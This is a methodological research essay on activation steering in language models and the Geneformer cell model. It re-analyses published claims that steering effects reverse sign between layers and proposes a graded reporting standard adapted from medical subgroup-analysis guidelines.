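If either of two components can produce the reversal on its own, testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. The researcher has to hold both fixed at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and 4,960 groups of three, before counting individual heads or neurons. If the reversal remains when single components are disabled, that is therefore weak evidence that they aren't involved.

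*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* found that cutting a single attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect in one version of its state-tracking task. In the other version, cutting any single connection removed at most 24%, and cutting a group of four removed about 69%. Cutting one of those four alone, at layer 23, reduced the effect by only 0.07 on the researchers' scale, but cutting the other three without it removed 0.26 less than cutting all four. A search that ranked connections by cutting them one at a time would have put it last of the four.

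Disabling the group of four had a larger effect than disabling 99% of 1,000 random groups of the same size, but at least one random group had a larger effect still. The largest random effect was 1.02. This exceeds the whole original effect of about 0.78, which implies that the model's preference reversed. Disabling enough connections can therefore create a reversal as well as remove one, so experiments on groups of components need random groups as controls.

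Agarwal and colleagues corrected 13 of 14 held-out errors of one kind in Llama-3.3-70B by subtracting a single direction. The same intervention changed almost nothing in Phi-4, although the sign decision appeared at a similar depth. The decision in Phi-4 was redundant, with about fifteen layers contributing to it, and the model typically favoured its chosen sign by a wide margin. The depth at which the decision appeared did not predict whether an intervention there would change it.

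Even a complete set of these experiments may not show which pathway the model normally uses, because a large steering vector can activate a pathway that plays little part in ordinary text. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* used vectors 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the relevant activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, the effect fell from 0.54 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.017 in Llama, which leaves very little to trace through the network.

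## Two published reversals re-examined

Kendiukhov's March 2026 result for Geneformer is easy to check because the paper lists the effect of every feature steered. Features at layer 17 pushed cells toward maturity, and features at layers 0 and 11 mostly pushed them away from it. Azizi and colleagues claim more broadly that CAA vectors often have the wrong sign because of a small component to which the model is extremely sensitive. We calculated the standard errors, p-values and mirror-test results below from the published figures.

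### Steering a cell toward maturity

Kendiukhov found the features with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Geneformer's dictionaries have 4,608 features per layer, of which 32 are active at a time. Each feature has a fixed direction d and an activation a, which says how strongly it is present. Steering multiplies that activation by a factor m:

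h′ = h + (m − 1)·a·d

With m = 1 nothing changes, and with m = 5 the model receives four extra helpings of whatever the feature was already contributing.

Kendiukhov steered fourteen "switch features", all more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. The test cells came from the least mature 30% of 481 immune cells, so there were at most 144 of them, and each feature was tested only on the cells where it was active. The maturity score is

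s = cos(z, late) − cos(z, early)

where z is the model's list of gene logits, and "late" and "early" are the typical gene activity of the most and least mature tenth of cells. The effect is the change in s from the unsteered run on the same cell, which is the right baseline. The table gives the results at m = 5. The last three columns are ours.

| Layer | Average shift of each feature (×10⁻³) | Cells moved toward maturity | Mean of the features | Standard error | One-sided p (t test) |
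|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31, −1.03, −1.11, −2.82, −1.67 | 54%, 29%, 31%, 8%, 47% | −1.26 | 0.51 | 0.034 |
| 5 | +2.79, −0.80 | 91%, 43% | +1.00 | 1.80 | 0.34 |
| 11 | −0.17, −1.45, −0.89, −1.39 | 44%, 0%, 28%, 32% | −0.98 | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| 17 | +0.96, +1.25, +2.46 | 100%, 100%, 100% | +1.56 | 0.46 | 0.039 |

Kendiukhov calls layer position "a near-perfect predictor of steering directionality". He proposes that early and middle layers hold raw patterns of genes that are active together, while the last layers hold a finished representation of the cell's type, so amplifying that representation would drive the cell toward its final state. Kendiukhov also notes that the trend isn't steady with depth, that the shifts are tiny, and that nobody has tried this in another model.

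In the original table, F3567 at layer 0 (shift of −1.11) and F3567 at layer 17 (+2.46) are different features that share a number by coincidence. Each layer has its own dictionary, and the number is only a position in it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, compared the dictionaries and found that only 2–3% of features at any layer match a feature at the next, and that no layer 0 feature has a match past layer 11. The intervention was therefore different at every layer in the table.

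### Fourteen features, however many cells

A feature that moves 100 out of 100 cells in the same direction certainly has that effect on cells of that kind. But the claim is about layers, and the evidence for layer 17 comes from three features. The feature has to be the unit of analysis, because testing the same three on a thousand more cells would add no information about the layer's other features, just as a thousand prompts from one template provide little information about other templates.

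If the four layer means are treated as normal estimates, the Gail–Simon test gives Q+ = 11.8 and Q− = 17.0, with p about 0.002. This greatly overstates the evidence, because a standard error estimated from only three features is imprecise. Layer 17's mean is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which gives a one-sided p of about 0.0004 under the normal distribution. Under the t distribution, which accounts for the imprecision, p is 0.039, about a hundred times larger.

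A reversal between layers 17 and 11 requires both one-sided tests to pass, so its p-value is the larger of the two, 0.039. This would be acceptable if Kendiukhov had named those layers beforehand. If any of the four layers could have supplied the positive effect, multiplying by four gives about 0.15. The result also depends on how we estimate the spread. If we assume that features vary equally at every layer, p becomes 0.02 for layer 17 and 0.06 for layer 11, so the weaker evidence is now at layer 11 instead of layer 17.

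The evidence is stronger for the negative side of the reversal than for the positive side. Eight of the nine features at layers 0 and 11 have negative shifts, which would happen about 2% of the time if each sign were a coin toss. All three features at layer 17 have positive shifts, which would happen by chance 12.5% of the time.

Shuffling the layer labels avoids assumptions about the spread. Five of the fourteen features have positive shifts, so three chosen at random would all be positive in 10 of the 364 possible choices (2.7%). Six of the 364 choices (1.6%) have a mean at least as high as layer 17's. These figures also don't account for layer 17 standing out only after the experiment. Multiplying them by four to correct for this gives 11% and 7%.

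The share of cells moved toward maturity gives a stronger result. Layer 17's features rank first, second and third of the fourteen, which would happen by chance 1 time in 364, or about 1% after multiplying by four. These shuffles all test whether layer 17 differs from the other layers, which is easier to show than a difference in sign. Still, the 100% figures are hard to attribute to chance.

### Why the last layer would behave differently anyway

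The 100% figures have a mundane explanation. Layer 17 is the last of Geneformer's eighteen layers, which are numbered from zero, and the autoencoders work on each layer's output. A change there therefore passes only through the final step, which turns activations into gene logits. The added vector is always a positive multiple of the same direction d, so it should move the logits in much the same way in every cell. We would expect even a random direction at layer 17 to move nearly all cells toward maturity or nearly all of them away from it.

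Kendiukhov chose these three features because they are more active in mature cells. Near the model's output, such a feature probably raises the logits of genes that mature cells express. The feature atlas describes the final layers as "prediction-focused". On this reading, the layer 17 result is what we would expect from features that help produce the output, and we don't need to assume that they specially control differentiation.

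The early features are more puzzling, because they also accompany maturity, yet amplifying them shifts cells away from it. One possible explanation is that multiplying a feature by five may take the activation well outside its normal range, and the model's response could then have little to do with what the feature usually does. The effect may also be uneven across cells. F1295 at layer 0 has a mean shift of −1.67, the second most negative in the table, although 47% of the cells moved toward maturity. A minority of large negative shifts may be producing much of that mean.

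*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) labels about 80% of the connections it traces in Geneformer "inhibitory", but the label describes the effect of removing the earlier feature. If removal lowers a later feature, the earlier one was supporting it, so the simplest prediction is that amplification raises it. Taking "inhibitory" at face value would reverse the expected sign, so the label doesn't support explaining the reversal by mostly inhibitory circuits.

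### The controls, and an experiment for one night

The steering study has the right baseline and two amplification factors, but Kendiukhov reports no suppression runs, no runs with random features and no attempt to match the strength of the push between layers. The missing suppression runs are the biggest gap because turning the same features down is this experiment's mirror test. If amplifying and suppressing a layer 11 feature both moved cells away from maturity, the negative shift would be mostly disruption. This test is feasible in this kind of model. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes steering a related network, AIDO.Cell, at its twelfth layer, where amplifying and suppressing individual features produced symmetric changes in gene expression.

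How the fourteen features were found also matters, because it determines how many candidates the search passed over. Kendiukhov credits the circuit-tracing study, but that study chose its source features by how richly they are annotated in biological databases. The fourteen can't have been chosen that way, since seven of them have no annotation.

A decisive experiment would test 25 switch features and 25 control features at each of the eighteen layers, with the controls matched for how often and how strongly they are active. The researcher would add and subtract every feature's direction in the same cells at two strengths, each set as a fixed fraction of the activation's length. With 25 features, a one-sided test has about an 80% chance of detecting a mean shift half as large as the standard deviation between features. Some layers may have fewer than 25 strong switch features, and the researcher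 would have to include weaker ones there.

The claim to test is that switch features have larger effects than the controls, in opposite directions at layers 17 and 11. If so, the next step is to amplify the layer 11 features while holding the layer 17 switch features at their unsteered values. If the negative effect works by suppressing the layer 17 features, it should then shrink.

These experiments need little compute. Kendiukhov's steering runs took 2.1 minutes in total on a laptop, or about 4.5 seconds for each combination of feature and factor. The larger design needs 3,600 such runs, which would take roughly four and a half hours at that rate.

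### Sharp and flat directions

Azizi and colleagues tested three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) on four tasks, using three layers for each combination of model and task. They built each CAA vector from 20 pairs of examples and tested it on 100 separate prompts. They report inverted vectors for sycophancy in all three models, for toxicity in Llama, and for refusal in Qwen and Llama. The "three of four tasks" figure counts every task with an inversion in at least one model, and the inversions occur in six of the twelve combinations of model and task.

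Their explanation starts from a loss L(v), which is low when the steered model gives high probability to a chosen first token, such as "I" for a refusal. Suppose we change the steering vector v by a small step s in some direction u. Then

L(v + s·u) ≈ L(v) + s·slope + ½·s²·curvature

The *steering Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v, and it gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Azizi and colleagues call the 15 with the largest absolute curvature *sharp* and the 15 with the smallest *flat*. The largest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer.

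The full matrix would have thousands of rows and columns, so they estimate 40 eigenvectors from 12 prompts, which takes about 40 seconds per layer. When they doubled the number of iterations from 40 to 80, the sharp share of the vector barely moved, so the sharp end of the estimate looks stable. But the method was still finding smaller curvatures, so the "flat" directions are only the flattest found so far.

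Their remedy, *sharp removal*, subtracts the sharp part of the vector:

v_cleaned = v − Σ (v · eᵢ)·eᵢ, over the 15 sharp directions eᵢ

This typically removes 1–5% of the vector's squared length, leaving a vector that points almost the same way, with a cosine above 0.974.

As for the cause, Azizi and colleagues show that the main part of the Hessian is

α² · average of JᵀCJ

where J describes how the later layers turn a small change in activations into changes in logits, and C depends on the output probabilities. Sharp directions are therefore those that the later layers amplify most. They argue that this amplification varies erratically from prompt to prompt and picks up surface features such as wording and format. If those features happen to go with the opposite of the intended behaviour, the CAA vector inverts. The flat directions, which the later layers barely amplify, would preserve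 the behaviour itself.

### Curvature has no sign

The decomposition is sound, but it explains a different failure from the intended one. Curvature is the same for u and −u, so it cannot determine the sign of a vector's effect, which for a small step depends on the slope.

In an invented example, a direction has a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 4. A step of +0.02 lowers the loss slightly, but a step of +0.1 raises it by 0.01, and a step of −0.1 raises it by 0.03. JᵀCJ can never be negative, so wherever it dominates, the curvature term harms the target behaviour in both directions. This is the disruption part of the mirror test. A large steering Hessian predicts that strong steering will do harm in both directions, but it doesn't predict that a vector points backwards.

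The paper's own results raise a second problem. If the sharp component caused the inversion, removing it should restore the correct sign. But Azizi and colleagues report that removing it barely changes the measurements at the first token, where they diagnose the inversion. The sign recovers only when they project the vector onto the flat directions and rescale the result to full length. That discards almost everything in the original vector, so it can't isolate the sharp component's effect.

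Stretching also affects the experiments on the sharp part alone. A component with 1–5% of the CAA vector's squared length has 10–22% of its length, so stretching it to full length makes it roughly 4.5 to 10 times as strong as it was in the CAA vector. In Llama, the stretched sharp vector moved the model's predictions about as far from normal as CAA did, and Azizi and colleagues conclude that the sharp part accounts for essentially all of CAA's effect on the predictions. But the sharp part was about six times its natural size in that test. Their removal test is better evidence, since taking the sharp part out of the CAA vector cut the divergence by a factor of three to four.

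### Are the vectors inverted at all?

The diagnosis is based on the steered P(target) − P(anti-target) at the first token, with no unsteered score subtracted. The table shows Azizi and colleagues' three examples of inversion and recovery. We added the last column, which gives the largest standard deviation between prompts at which the CAA figure would be significantly below zero in a one-sided 5% test on 100 prompts.

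| Task, model and layer | CAA | Flat vector | Prompts still "anti-steered" by the flat vector | Standard deviation must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Mistral, layer 19 | −0.028 | +0.317 | 59% | 0.17 |
| Toxicity, Llama, layer 20 | −0.010 | +0.390 | 63% | 0.06 |
| Refusal, Qwen, layer 20 | −0.006 | +0.013 | 71% | 0.04 |

The measure ranges from −1 to +1, and individual prompts in Llama's refusal task reached −0.48 with the sharp vector, so a standard deviation below 0.04 would be rather small. The paper gives no standard errors for these figures. Even if −0.006 is reliably below zero, the unsteered score may have been even lower.

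The fourth column is also a problem. In all three examples of recovery, most prompts still count as anti-steered, even though these are the layers where the flat vector does best. The rates are averages over ten strengths, and the mean scores may not be. Even so, a measure that counts 71% of prompts as anti-steered when the sign has recovered isn't measuring what its name suggests.

Results with random vectors suggest the same fault. These vectors "anti-steer" 60–86% of prompts in most conditions. A random vector should move about half the prompts each way, unless it does general damage or the starting level was already negative. Either way, the sensible baseline is 60–86%, not zero or 50%. Azizi and colleagues report that the sharp vector reversed the behaviour in all 36 conditions, with rates of 53–100%. By our count, 19 of those rates are no higher than 86%. The other 17 are more convincing,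 particularly those for Llama's refusal task, where the rate is 100% at every layer. The flat vector also beat random ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though at layers chosen to suit it.

The refusal measure has a simpler defect. Its target token is "I", and many compliant answers also start that way. One of the paper's sample responses, to a request for a romance scam script, begins "I'd be happy to help you brainstorm". One of its sample refusals begins "Creating a fake charity website is illegal and unethical". The first-token measure would count the romance scam response as a refusal and miss the charity website refusal.

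### The mirror test on refusals

Whole responses are better evidence. Azizi and colleagues generated answers to 50 harmful requests at α = 5 and counted refusals mainly by keywords. CAA, which was supposed to strengthen refusal, cut the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44% in Qwen and from 62% to 24–52% in Llama. The drop at Qwen's layer 10, from 39 refusals to 22, is unlikely to be due to chance. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.005 even if the two sets of refusals overlapped as little as possible.

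They also ran the negative of the vector, which makes the mirror test possible.

| Model and layer | Unsteered | +CAA | −CAA | Directional part | Disruption part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 10 | 78% | 44% | 68% | −12 points | −22 points |
| Llama, layer 14 | 62% | 24% | 38% | −7 points | −31 points |

Steering with either sign lowered refusal in both models, and the disruption part was larger than the directional part in each. There is some evidence of inversion in Qwen, where the directional part is −12 points, with a standard error of about 5 if we treat the two steered runs as independent. The evidence in Llama is weak, at −7 points with a standard error of about 4.6. A backwards vector should have raised refusal above the baseline when flipped, but neither did.

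The sycophancy results are consistent with this. Flipping the vector made the answers worse in six of ten conditions and better in four, although sycophancy had appeared inverted in all three models on the first-token measure. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not purely directional", but we think most of it isn't directional at this strength.

At lower strengths, the vector does push the same layer of Qwen toward refusal, at least on safe prompts. To check for excessive caution, Azizi and colleagues steered toward refusal on 100 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a process in Linux. A judge model found false refusals in 4% of unsteered answers and 16% with CAA at α = 1. At α = 2, 53% of the answers were full refusals.

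In another comparison, CAA at Qwen's layer 10 reached 92% refusal, versus 44% in the main experiment. The two vectors may differ, since the sharp part is about 1% of the squared length in one and 4.6% in the other. Steering strength could also explain the gap, as in the vision-language model whose refusals rose at α = 1 and collapsed at α = 4. Differences in prompts or scoring could explain it too. On Mistral, a keyword count classified 12% of unsteered answers as refusals, while a judge model classified 52% as refusals.

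### Sharp removal holds up

Sharp removal outperformed CAA in all 25 conditions in which Azizi and colleagues scored generated text, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. They repeated the ten sycophancy conditions with 200 prompts each, and sharp removal again did better in all ten, though the smallest gain was only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditions share models and prompts, so the results are weaker evidence than 25 independent successes, but it seems unlikely that they are due to chance.

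Refusal improved the most. At Qwen's layer 10, the cleaned vector reached 98% refusal, 20 points above the unsteered model. Removing a single sharp direction raised refusal from 44% to 90%. On Mistral, where a judge model scored the answers, full refusals rose from 52% unsteered to 68% with CAA and 88% with the cleaned vector. Side effects were also milder. On the safe prompts at α = 2, Qwen refused outright 6% of the time with the cleaned vector, compared with 53% under CAA.

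For sycophancy, most of the gain comes from avoiding damage. In Llama at layer 14, even the best setting only returned honesty to its unsteered level, so the steering effect there was about zero by the usual definition.

The refusal gains also count against the word "inversion". The cleaned vector is within about 13 degrees of the original and has the intended effect. The CAA vector is better described as pointing roughly the right way but carrying a small component that wrecks the output at high strength. The large disruption parts and Azizi and colleagues' description of sharp directions as "noise" both fit this explanation better than they fit a wrong sign.

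Showing that sharpness is the reason would require removing an equally long piece of the vector in a random direction and scoring the generated text in the same way. The paper does compare sharp removal with removing the directions of greatest variance, and sharp removal did better, but only on the first-token measure in one condition.

Testing for inversion requires very little new work. For the first-token results, it only requires subtracting each prompt's unsteered score from its steered score. For refusal, it requires running the harmful and safe prompts at +α and −α, with α from 0.5 to 5, and using the same judge for all the answers. This would show whether the vector ever has the opposite of its intended effect or only breaks the model when α is too large.

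## What a report of a reversal should contain

Kendiukhov published no suppression runs, and Azizi and colleagues did not subtract the unsteered scores. Readers can't settle how to interpret either reversal without those numbers. Neither omission broke a rule, because interpretability doesn't seem to have an established standard for reporting reversals. Medicine has several standards for reporting effects that vary between groups of patients, and much of what they require also applies to interpretability.

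### What the medical standards ask

Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, start from the problem that most claims about subgroups never get a replication, so readers need some other way to judge them. They gathered 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications. A panel of 15 then reduced these to five questions for a single trial, known as ICEMAN:

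1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did the researchers test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is continuous, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-off points?

The assessor answers each question on a four-step scale and then rates the claim as a whole. The overall rating has four bands, which correspond roughly to a probability below 25%, 25–50%, 51–75% or above 75% that the difference is real. No formula turns the answers into a rating. The p-value counts no more than the other answers, so a claim with a tiny p-value and no other support can still get a low rating.

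The group's manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (2020), explains why predicting the direction matters. In one trial, researchers expected the drug vasopressin to help most in severe septic shock. The risk ratio for death was 1.04 in the more severe cases and 0.74 in the less severe ones, the opposite of what they expected. ICEMAN gives a wrong prediction its lowest rating, the same one it gives a finding made after the fact. An early aspirin trial found a benefit in men but not in women, a difference the researchers had not predicted. Many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years, but later trials did not confirm the difference.

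The manual also accidentally illustrates why directions need to be written down carefully. It describes a trial of two kinds of nail for broken shin bones. On one page, it reports that "reamed" nails did better in closed fractures and possibly worse in open ones. Two pages later, it reports that they did better in open fractures but not in closed ones.

ICEMAN applies only to groups whose membership the treatment can't change. In a trial of intensive insulin therapy, the treatment seemed to raise deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and lower them among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so the treated and untreated short-stay groups contained different kinds of patients. A steering researcher would make the same mistake by grouping prompts by the length or coherence of the steered answer.

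ICEMAN's third question is too weak for reversals, for the same reason as in MERIT-HF. The manual's example of strong evidence is a trial of tranexamic acid in bleeding patients, in which the risk ratio for death from bleeding was 0.68 with treatment in the first hour and 1.44 with treatment after three hours. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, but it does not establish whether late treatment does harm.

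Schandelmaier and colleagues have not measured how well different raters agree, and they doubt there will ever be enough replications to check whether high ratings go to true claims. But interpretability researchers can repeat most steering experiments in hours or days, so they could find out whether a rating predicts replication.

CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, covers what researchers disclose and leaves the judgement to readers. The current version is *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the reasons for each item. Researchers should report which subgroups they examined, why, and which analyses they had planned. They should give the difference between subgroups with a confidence interval as well as any p-value, and state whether and how they allowed for multiple comparisons.

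These requests respond to poor practice. In one survey of 72 surgical trials, 27 reported a total of 54 subgroup analyses. Researchers had planned only 9% of these analyses in advance.

Two less obvious items are just as useful for steering. The first, which is new, is the treatment patients actually received, which often differs from the plan. For steering, this is the measured size of the push at each layer. The second is the exclusions in each group, with reasons. For steering, these are the incoherent outputs under each sign.

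Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, object to testing one characteristic at a time. They recommend grouping patients by their predicted risk of a bad outcome, then reporting absolute effects, relative effects and serious harms in each group. They illustrate this with an imaginary treatment that cuts everyone's odds of a bad outcome by a quarter but also harms 1% of patients. The treatment lowers a 20% risk by about 4.2 percentage points, which outweighs the harm, but it lowers a 2% risk by only 0.5 points, which does not. The net effect changes sign even though the reduction in odds and the rate of harm are the same for every patient.

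A steering vector can also raise the refusal rate on some prompts and lower it on others. Suppose it doubles the odds of refusal on every prompt but makes 5% of outputs incoherent, and incoherent outputs don't count as refusals. A refusal rate of 50% would rise to 63%, while a rate of 95% would fall to 93%. Reporting effects by unsteered refusal rate would reveal this reversal.

If the model samples its tokens at random, the researcher should group prompts using a separate unsteered run. The model will, on average, refuse fewer of the prompts it happened to refuse in one run when it sees them again, with or without steering. Kent and colleagues similarly warn against building the risk model from untreated patients alone, because even slight overfitting can create a false interaction.

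### What interpretability researchers have proposed

The SteerCheck audit is the closest thing to a trial protocol in steering research. Luo and colleagues fixed their tests, pass marks, number of controls and stopping rules before seeing the results each would apply to. They recorded a digital fingerprint of every direction before opening the confirmation outputs, and they kept every failed, aborted or superseded run. When a later analysis changed how they interpreted one set of controls, they labelled that analysis post hoc and left the original negative verdict in place.

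They also checked whether any vector could pass their test. With 100 controls in each of three families, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met their limit of 0.01. They calculated that they needed at least 299 controls per family. In a later experiment, vectors for switching language passed the full test in two models, so a failure by another vector is more informative.

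Besides its tests on randomised networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers declare what they want to explain and report their uncertainty. It also warns against measuring one thing and claiming another. An example would be claiming that layer 20 suppresses refusal when the only evidence is that adding a vector there lowers refusal.

### A proposed standard

The list below is a proposal for reporting reversals in steering experiments. It combines the medical and interpretability standards with safeguards against errors in published steering work. Nobody has tested it yet, whereas 17 trial investigators, reviewers and editors tested ICEMAN before its release.

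| Item | What to report | Source, or the failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Effect and baseline | The behaviour measure, the prompts, and the change from the unsteered model on the same prompts | ICEMAN's demand for one outcome and one effect measure; mistaking a steered level for an effect |
| 2. Orientation and dose | How the examples fix the vector's direction, how far apart they lie along it, which tokens receive it, and the push as a share of activation length at each layer | CONSORT's item on treatment as received; arbitrary PCA signs |
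| 3. Every cell tried | All layers, strengths, contexts, vectors and scoring rules, including failed and discarded runs | CONSORT; Luo and colleagues |
| 4. Per-prompt results | How many prompts moved each way, how many switched between layers, effects by unsteered score, and exclusions under each sign | Kent and colleagues; averages that a few prompts can reverse |
| 5. Intervals | A simultaneous band over the whole search | CONSORT; chance reversals among many layers |
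| 6. Test of opposite signs | A one-sided test in each direction, against the smallest effect that matters | Gail and Simon; mistaking a difference for a reversal |
| 7. Mirror test and controls | The effects of +v and −v separately, and the effects of matched control directions | Luo and colleagues; mistaking general damage for a reversed effect |
| 8. New prompts and a second model | Results on prompts that played no part in finding the reversal, and in another model | ICEMAN's question on earlier evidence; exaggerated effects at hand-picked layers |
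| 9. Planned or found afterwards | Any prediction, its direction, and when the researcher recorded it | ICEMAN's first question; CONSORT |

A held-out set of prompts gives less protection if the researcher tests ten reversals on it and reports only the one that survives. Bi and colleagues similarly argue that, with clusters, even a test on independent data can leave a selection problem if researchers picked the claim from many candidates. Item 8 should therefore include the number of reversals tested on the held-out set.

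On item 9, the advice in medicine is getting more specific. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* (2026) asks researchers to state the expected direction in the protocol. A plan to compare layers doesn't count for much if it states no direction, because the researcher can then explain any result.

### Four grades of claim

Medical reviewers already grade the wording of subgroup claims. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* uses a scale that runs from no claim to a possible difference, a likely difference and a strong claim. Two reviewers judge each claim by where it appears and whether words such as "might" soften it. This scale measures only how strongly researchers word a claim, and a separate scale, ICEMAN, rates the evidence for it. The grades proposed here tie the wording to the evidence.

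| Grade | Evidence needed | Wording an author may use |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | Two estimates with opposite signs, with their intervals and items 1, 2, 3 and 9 | "The estimated effect was positive at layer 12 and negative at layer 20. We found this among 68 results and have not tested it further." |
| Statistically supported | Items 1 to 7 and 9. Both effects exceed the smallest that matters, after correction for the search, and the reversal is larger than matched controls usually produce | "On prompts of this kind, the effect of this vector changes sign between layers 12 and 20 of this model." |
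| Replicated | All of the above, plus the same signs at the same layers on new prompts and with a rebuilt vector | "The reversal held on new prompts and with a new vector in this model." Any wider claim names the other models that show it. |
| Mechanistically explained | A replicated reversal, plus an intervention that the researcher predicted would remove it and that does so when matched control interventions don't | "This component contributes to the reversal in this model." |

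Kendiukhov's reversal in Geneformer would count as observed. The wording for the top grade is modest because other components may contribute too.

Exploratory work needs freedom, and the best findings are often ones nobody planned. The lowest grade is for such findings, so it requires no prediction, significance test or second model. Researchers only have to describe what they did and how many results they looked at.

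Chen and colleagues describe a similar compromise for drug trials, a workflow called WATCH. Researchers write down the outside evidence for each characteristic before the analysis, explore the data, and avoid confirmatory language afterwards. Chen and colleagues also suggest reading p-values on a continuous scale of surprise, which is a sensible way to think about an unplanned reversal. On the usual version of that scale, a p-value of 0.07 is slightly less surprising than four heads in four coin tosses.

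A more serious objection is that strict thresholds can hide harm. If a vector meant to strengthen refusal seems to weaken it in one language, users of that language shouldn't have to wait for a significant result to hear about it. Tanniou and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on subgroup methods in medical statistics and found none devoted to harms that affect only some subgroups. But *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* strongly discourages using any threshold to choose which harms to report.

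For safety behaviours, the researcher should choose a harm margin in advance and report in the main text every estimated loss that exceeds it, whatever the p-value. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the estimate is −2.5 with a standard error of 1.4. The 95% interval runs from −5.2 to +0.2, so the loss isn't statistically significant, but a loss of 5 points is still possible. If a study is too small to rule out a loss beyond the margin, the researcher should say so, even if the estimate looks harmless.

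This rule will produce false alarms. With that standard error and no true effects, a sweep of 32 layers would produce, on average, two or three estimates beyond the margin. That seems acceptable if each warning is reported with its interval and the number of layers tested. The finding still counts only as observed, so nobody should design a fix around it before testing it again.

### A completed form

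In this invented example, a researcher steers Model A, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, toward refusing harmful requests. In a first sweep on 600 prompts, the effect appears to reverse between layers 12 and 20, so the researcher tests those two layers on new prompts. Effects are directional parts, in percentage points. A prompt "moved toward refusal" if the model refuses it under +v but not under −v, and "moved away" in the opposite case.

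| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Effect and baseline | Share of harmful requests refused, according to a classifier checked against human labels. Unsteered, +v and −v runs on the same prompts, with greedy decoding. |
| 2. Orientation and dose | At each layer, v is the mean over 275 refusing answers minus the mean over 275 complying ones. The two groups are 3.1 standard deviations apart at layer 12 and 2.6 at layer 20. The push is 10% of the average activation length at both layers, on every generated token. |
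| 3. Every cell tried | 17 layers at three strengths, plus 17 results from an earlier vector, discarded because it came from only 20 pairs. Total: 68. |
| 4. Per-prompt results | 2,000 new prompts. Layer 12: 480 moved toward refusal, 140 away. Layer 20: 120 toward, 220 away. 150 moved toward refusal at layer 12 and away from it at layer 20. Effects by unsteered score are in an appendix. Another 46 prompts were left out for incoherent outputs, mostly under +v. Counting those outputs as non-refusals gives effects of +7.9 and −2.8. |
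| 5. Intervals | First sweep, 95% band over all 68 results: +9.0 (+5.8 to +12.2) at layer 12 and −3.5 (−5.9 to −1.1) at layer 20. |
| 6. Test of opposite signs | New prompts: +8.5 (standard error 0.59) and −2.5 (0.46). Smallest effect that matters, set beforehand: 1 point. The larger of the two one-sided p-values is 0.0005. |
| 7. Mirror test and controls | Change from unsteered at layer 12: +7.0 under +v, −10.0 under −v. At layer 20: −3.5 under +v, +1.5 under −v. None of 39 random vectors, matched by KL divergence, had effects this large in both directions (p = 0.025). |
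| 8. New prompts and a second model | This was the only reversal tested on new prompts. A vector from 275 fresh pairs gave +8.1 and −2.2. In Model B, the effects at the same layers were +6.1 (0.6) and +0.4 (0.5). |
| 9. Planned or found afterwards | The sweep suggested the two layers. The researcher recorded them and the expected signs before running the new prompts. Found afterwards: 92 of the 150 switching prompts are about drugs. |
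| Grade | Replicated in Model A. |

The effect at layer 20 shrank from −3.5 to −2.5 on the new prompts, as one would expect when a layer is picked from a sweep for its striking effect. The report should quote the −2.5. In Model B, the 90% interval at layer 20 runs from −0.4 to +1.2, which rules out a loss of 1 point there. The researcher can't claim that the effect reverses at this depth in language models generally, and Model B could still have a reversal at another layer.

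The pattern in drug questions might be the most interesting entry on the form, but its grade is only "observed". To test it, the researcher would write new prompts about drugs and other subjects, and predict that the negative effect at layer 20 will be larger for the drug prompts. The top grade would require an experiment on the model's components, such as holding a suspected attention head at its unsteered output.

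### A smaller version for large models

Completing the form required generating about 430,000 answers, three quarters of them for the random vectors. That's manageable for an 8-billion-parameter model but could take a great deal of compute for one a hundred times larger.

Defining the effect, fixing the vector's orientation, listing every result and recording predictions require almost no computing, and the per-prompt counts come from outputs the researcher already has. A minimal version of the form keeps all of these and tests two layers, chosen in advance, at one strength. Each of 620 prompts is run once unsteered and once under each sign at each layer, for a total of 3,100 answers. If prompts vary as much as they do at layer 20 in the example, this gives an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of about 2 points.

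Without controls, the result counts only as observed, though the researcher can add that both one-sided tests passed. Adding 19 random vectors as controls takes about 47,000 more answers and allows the result to reach the second grade. Multiple-choice questions take less compute, because the model needs one pass per prompt rather than the hundreds needed to write an answer, but the conclusion then covers only multiple-choice behaviour.

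The researcher can choose the two layers from a sweep of a smaller model in the same family. This could easily miss a reversal, because the sign may not flip at the same depth in the larger model. It wouldn't make a false reversal more likely, because the researcher chose the layers without seeing the larger model's results.
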